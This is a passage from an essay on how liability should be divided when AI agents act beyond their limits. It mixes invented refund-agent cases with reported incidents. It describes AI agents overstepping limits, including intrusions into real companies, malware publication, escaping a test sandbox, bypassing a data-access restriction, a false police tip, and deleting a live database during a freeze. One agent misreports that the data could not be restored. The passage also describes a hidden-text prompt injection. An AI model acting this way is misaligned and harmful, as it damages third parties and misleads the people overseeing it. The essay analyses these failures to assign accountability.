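In a busy December, the manager raises the limit to £2,000 to clear a backlog. A customer complains about a missing cushion, and the agent refunds £1,400 for the whole sofa. The shop may change its own limit, but it has taken the agent beyond what anyone tested. The shop could have prevented the loss by testing larger refunds first, so it should normally bear the loss. The builder could have helped by requiring a second person to approve the change. If the builder advertised the agent for refunds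 of any size, it should share the loss.

Suppose instead that a maker's update stops the agent from asking for a photograph of any damage, so it takes the customer's word for it. Over a weekend the agent pays 400 unjustified refunds averaging £150, or £60,000 in total. No refund exceeds £200, but the shop never tested this version. The model developer and the builder could have tested the update, announced it and let customers keep the old version for a while. The shop couldn't have tested a change it didn't know about, but it could have limited the loss to £10,000 with the £5,000 daily cap. A shop that had turned the cap off should therefore bear some of the remaining £50,000.

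In the third case, an outsider sends an email with instructions hidden in white text, telling the agent to refund 25 other customers' orders, at £200 each, to a new card. The outsider is the most to blame but probably can't be found. The shop's staff would have seen an ordinary complaint. The model developer can make its model more resistant to such tricks, but not immune. The builder could have taken the easiest and most reliable precaution by letting the agent send refunds only to the card that paid for the sender's own order. If it left that check out, it should bear most of the £5,000 loss.

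Access controls don't help in the last case. A customer writes that a £180 heater caught fire and burned their hand, and threatens to call a solicitor unless they get their money back. The agent treats this as a refund request. It pays £180 to the right card, apologises for the faulty heater and closes the case. Nobody investigates the fire, and other customers keep using the same model.

The builder could have tested the agent on messages that mix refunds with injuries or legal threats, and the shop could have asked whether it had done so. Either could also have added a crude filter for words such as "solicitor" and "burned". Suppose 10 in every 10,000 emails contain a serious claim, and the filter catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the others. Staff would spend 25 hours reading about 500 harmless emails at three minutes each. If staff cost £20 an hour and a missed claim costs £1,000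 on average, the shop spends about £500 to avoid £9,000 of losses. False alarms do much less harm here than in a car that stops on a fast road, because an email can safely wait an hour.

In the first three cases, the shop mostly loses its own money and has to work out how much it can recover from the makers. In the heater case, other people may get hurt. If someone else is burned because nobody acted on the warning, the shop should be liable to them first, since it chose to let an agent read its safety complaints. It could then seek a contribution from the builder if the builder had sold the agent to handle customer complaints without testing it on reports of injuries.

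### Can the idea survive general-purpose agents?

An agent with ten tools can carry out 100,000 different sequences of five actions, even without counting differences in what the emails say, so nobody can test them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation either, so the first requirement for tests is to cover the essential scenarios in the design. Khlaaf makes a similar comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose.

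An envelope also reduces the number of different action sequences an agent can carry out. With only three tools, the refund agent can arrange five actions in 243 ways. Its risks are also easier to predict. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can work out the hazards of a specific function from what it does and where it runs, which they can't do for a general-purpose system.

This works well for a refund agent, but less well for a personal assistant whose owner gives it a new task every morning. Hsu and colleagues face the same problem with platforms where bank employees build their own agents, and concede that a single profile for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything". They would give each agent its own narrower profile and have software enforce a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. A personal assistant could have a similar ceiling, with a narrower policy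 for each task. Nobody would have tested each morning's task in advance, so the ceiling should exclude anything whose failure the owner couldn't accept.

Even for a single business, an envelope can be too broad to restrict the agent or too narrow to be practical. One test for breadth is to name something the agent might plausibly do in that business and show that the envelope would stop it. "Refunds only to the original card" passes this test, but "everyday office work" does not. An envelope is too narrow if the agent has to hand over too many cases to staff. If it hands over 60% of them, staff will probably start approving them without reading, or someone will raise the limit in a hurry. It would be safer to widen the envelope in steps and test each one.

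Makers may also draft limits to avoid liability, as they could with a car's domain. An agent's operator has a similar temptation, since the shop could write "never pay an unjustified refund" into the envelope and then blame the builder for every mistake. Hsu and colleagues recognise that both institutions and vendors want favourable classifications, and they would disregard any claim made without evidence.

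The narrow rule suggested for cars would work here too. A maker's limit would shift a loss to the operator only if the operator could check the limit and the maker couldn't cheaply enforce it. The person with the burned hand never agreed to the envelope, so it should affect only how the shop, the builder and the developer divide the loss. Interface reaches a compatible conclusion, that the best division of liability leaves neither users nor developers "fully off the hook".

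Frequent updates are the hardest problem. A car's driving software changes too, but an agent's model, tools and instructions may all change within a month, and different firms may control them. In Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, a profile expires after a month, or sooner if there is a material change. When a vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. Cuneo and colleagues would retest only what the change affects. A new source of bills would need security and privacy tests, but the checks on payments could stay as they were.

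The shop could keep 500 old emails with known correct answers and run the agent on them overnight after each update. This test would almost certainly reveal that the agent had stopped asking for photographs, but it would be much worse at revealing rare mistakes. If the new version mishandles one email in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no such email. The sample should therefore include a much higher share of emails about injuries and legal threats than the shop normally receives.

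Retesting also takes time, and someone has to bear any losses in the meantime. If the maker gives notice and keeps the old version running, the shop can finish its tests before switching, and should bear more of the loss if it doesn't. If the maker replaces the model without notice, the maker should bear the losses this causes until the shop has had a fair chance to discover the change.

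## Who would have been liable in the agent failures of 2025 and 2026

The garden centre and furniture shop examples are invented, but real agents have also acted outside the limits that somebody set or assumed for them. No court or regulator appears to have decided who is liable in any of the cases below, so what this section says about who would pay is legal analysis. Most of the facts come from the companies that would have to pay.

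### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can break into computers. It gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. A partner firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during Irregular's exercises. The September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

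Anthropic told each model in the instructions that it had no internet access, but neither firm knew that a misconfiguration had left Irregular's test machines online.

Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't stop it from going online. The statement may have made things worse, since Anthropic thinks the models might have treated real systems differently if they had known about the connection. The instructions also didn't list which systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. Either firm could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the tests.

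In the most serious intrusion, a model took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company's live database. In another, a model published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

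#### What the models' reasoning suggests about fault

All four models had some evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software, first reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems and stopped when it worked out that they were real. According to SecurityWeek, 87% of the reasoning of the fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, treated the systems as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party.

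In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind about the three it had studied in depth, and thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This makes little difference to the victims, because Anthropic both made the models and ran the tests. It would matter much more if a customer had run the tests, because an operational failure would suggest that the customer was liable, while a fault in the model would suggest that the maker was.

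Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest how a court might separate fault in the instructions from fault in the model. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Clearer instructions would therefore have made that attack less likely, which puts some of the blame on whoever wrote the original ones. For Mythos 5, making it clearer that the internet was real had no meaningful effect until the evidence was unambiguous, so the model itself seems more at fault.

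The research model stopped its attack during the incident, but the same method makes it look less safe than that suggests, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. A court assessing whether a model is defective should consider how the model usually behaves as well as what it did during the incident.

Re-running an agent with one condition changed could give courts better evidence than they have had about people, since nobody can replay a human driver's last ten seconds with a bigger road sign. But the maker controls the model and most of the records, so a customer who blames the maker would need a court order to get access to both.

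Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents to compare its models. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. An American claimant could use the newer models as evidence that a safer design was possible. Anthropic could reply that it didn't yet know how to build a safer model when it trained Mythos 5. It also warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

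#### Who would pay the companies

Anthropic would pay whether the law held the operator or the maker liable, because it trained the models, decided to test them, and ran them without the safeguards it gives customers. Irregular might have to share the loss, since it built the machines and gave a fictional company a name that belonged to a real one. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A court probably wouldn't read that as a promise to bear Irregular's share, since it describes how Anthropic reviews its own mistakes.

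A foreseeability test gives much the same result. A firm that sets an agent to attack computers should expect that a test network may be misconfigured, and checking takes little effort. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models.

Paying the victims through an insurer would work less well here than it does for cars. An insurer generally can't sue its own policyholder, and here the policyholder, Anthropic, is also the maker. Unless Irregular contributed, the insurer would bear the whole loss, and Anthropic would have a financial reason to take more care only if its premiums went up. The same would be true of a robotaxi company that builds and runs its own cars.

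Under current law, the companies would probably have to sue for negligence, and would have the same difficulty as the haulier in recovering purely financial losses. They might argue that deleted or corrupted data counts as damaged property. The main American computer crime statute also lets some victims sue, but only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular appears to have intended that. California's AB 316 would stop Anthropic from arguing that the model acted autonomously, but the companies would still have to show that someone intended the unauthorised access.

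### Two variations on the same failure

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of their test environment, unlike Anthropic's, which found a connection already open. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to the disclosure, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safety filters for the test.

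A car maker that fits a sound lock has a good defence if a user defeats it. OpenAI can't use that defence, because its own models, not a user, got past its safeguards. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, since nobody knew about the flaw. That might defeat a negligence claim, but it wouldn't help under a rule that makes the operator or maker pay regardless of fault.

In the other case, the operator and the maker were different organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was again running without its usual safeguards, but this time the tester had deliberately given it internet access.

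The institute, like a doctor who prescribes a drug outside its licence, is an expert user with a good reason to take the risk. It knew that the safeguards were off, and it was better able than Anthropic to restrict which sites the model could reach. The institute should therefore bear most of any loss, unless the model did not follow clear instructions about where it could go, in which case Anthropic should pay more. A third party whose system the model entered had no part in the arrangement and should be able to claim from either the institute or Anthropic.

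### The false murder tip

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. Late on 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website contained no description.

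The model was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it wasn't forbidden to submit forms. A usage policy that lists what is forbidden and allows everything else has the same weakness. Anthropic could argue that a false tip to murder detectives was obviously "destructive", but that would make the model's failure look worse.

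The model had enough information to recognize the problem, because the page was about a murder and the form went to the police. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the police received a false tip either way. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by using software to block every submission or by using saved copies of web pages.

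A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Park (2026) summarizes Anthropic's October report in Korean in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. According to this summary, Anthropic thinks clearer boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but also that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

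The tip did little harm. The police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable", though this was not a legal finding.

Anthropic was again both operator and maker, so it would be responsible under any of the four answers. But there is almost no loss to compensate. Even if detectives had spent a week on the tip, the police might not recover the cost, because American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the cost of ordinary public services. If the tip had falsely named someone, that person would have a better claim. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove a crime, because making a false report is generally a crime only if somebody knows it is false, and nobody at Anthropic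 knew that the report existed.

Regulators can deal with this kind of failure more easily than courts can. The UK's vehicle regulator will be able to issue redress notices, but there is no equivalent for agents. The October disclosures did prompt a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

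The loss would be much easier to value in another case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Mythos 5 got around a restriction and took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. The agency could reasonably ask Anthropic for the fee, and might not need to prove carelessness, because Anthropic received something it should have paid for.

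### The Replit database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for its customers, using models that other firms developed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission.

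The customer, Lemkin, had stated a very clear limit. The freeze was in the agent's instructions, and the agent later acknowledged breaking it. But Lemkin had no switch to enforce it. Only Replit could have provided one, or kept the agent's working copy of the database separate from the live one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and add a mode that let customers plan with the agent without it changing anything. The dispute doesn't appear to have reached a court.

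The case for making Lemkin, the operator, pay is weak. Lemkin chose to let an experimental agent work near live data and could have kept an independent backup. But Lemkin didn't choose to use the agent to delete data, and had forbidden it from doing so. The narrow rule suggested for cars wouldn't shift the loss to Lemkin either, because Replit announced its fix within days and so could evidently have enforced the freeze.

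The maker would therefore bear most of the loss under either answer that focuses on it. A maker can easily foresee that a coding agent with permission to delete a database may delete one. Replit might try to recover the loss from the model's developer, but the developer could reply that Replit had given the model that permission.

Lemkin would have a weaker claim under existing law. Standard terms for online software usually limit what the supplier owes, and the new European Directive doesn't cover business data. Once the Directive applies, a hobbyist in the EU who loses family photographs to a similar agent could have a better claim than a business that loses its customer list.

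Compulsory insurance modelled on the UK scheme for cars probably wouldn't pay Lemkin. That scheme covers injured pedestrians but not damage to the insured car, and a customer's own database is more like the car. If the deletion had harmed the executives listed in the database, they would be like the pedestrians.

The loss was small because Lemkin restored the data, which the agent had wrongly told him was impossible. If he had believed this and paid someone £10,000 to rebuild the records by hand, that money should count as part of the harm the agent caused, even though a working backup existed.

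### Where the four answers lead

The table shows who would bear the loss if each answer were the law, assuming somebody suffered a loss worth claiming. That is doubtful for the false tip.

| Case | Operator pays | Maker pays | Insurer pays first | Depends on foreseeable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | Anthropic, perhaps with Irregular | Anthropic | Insurer, with little to recover | Anthropic, perhaps with Irregular |
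| The UK institute's test | The institute | Anthropic | Insurer, which may recover part from Anthropic | Mostly the institute |
| The false tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | Insurer, with nobody else to pursue | Anthropic |
| The Replit database | Lemkin | Replit | Lemkin, as the loss falls outside the cover | Mostly Replit |

The answer to the liability question matters most when the operator and the maker are different parties. In the two cases where they were, a foreseeability test gives different results, and prior instructions don't explain either one. The institute controlled the network and could have enforced a limit on where the model went, whereas Lemkin could only give instructions.

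None of the four answers helps a victim who doesn't know what happened. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found the fourth only in August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Only the firm that would have to pay could have discovered most of these failures. Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but a less candid company could have saved money by not looking. A liability rule for agents therefore needs to include a duty to keep records, search them and tell the people affected within a fixed time.
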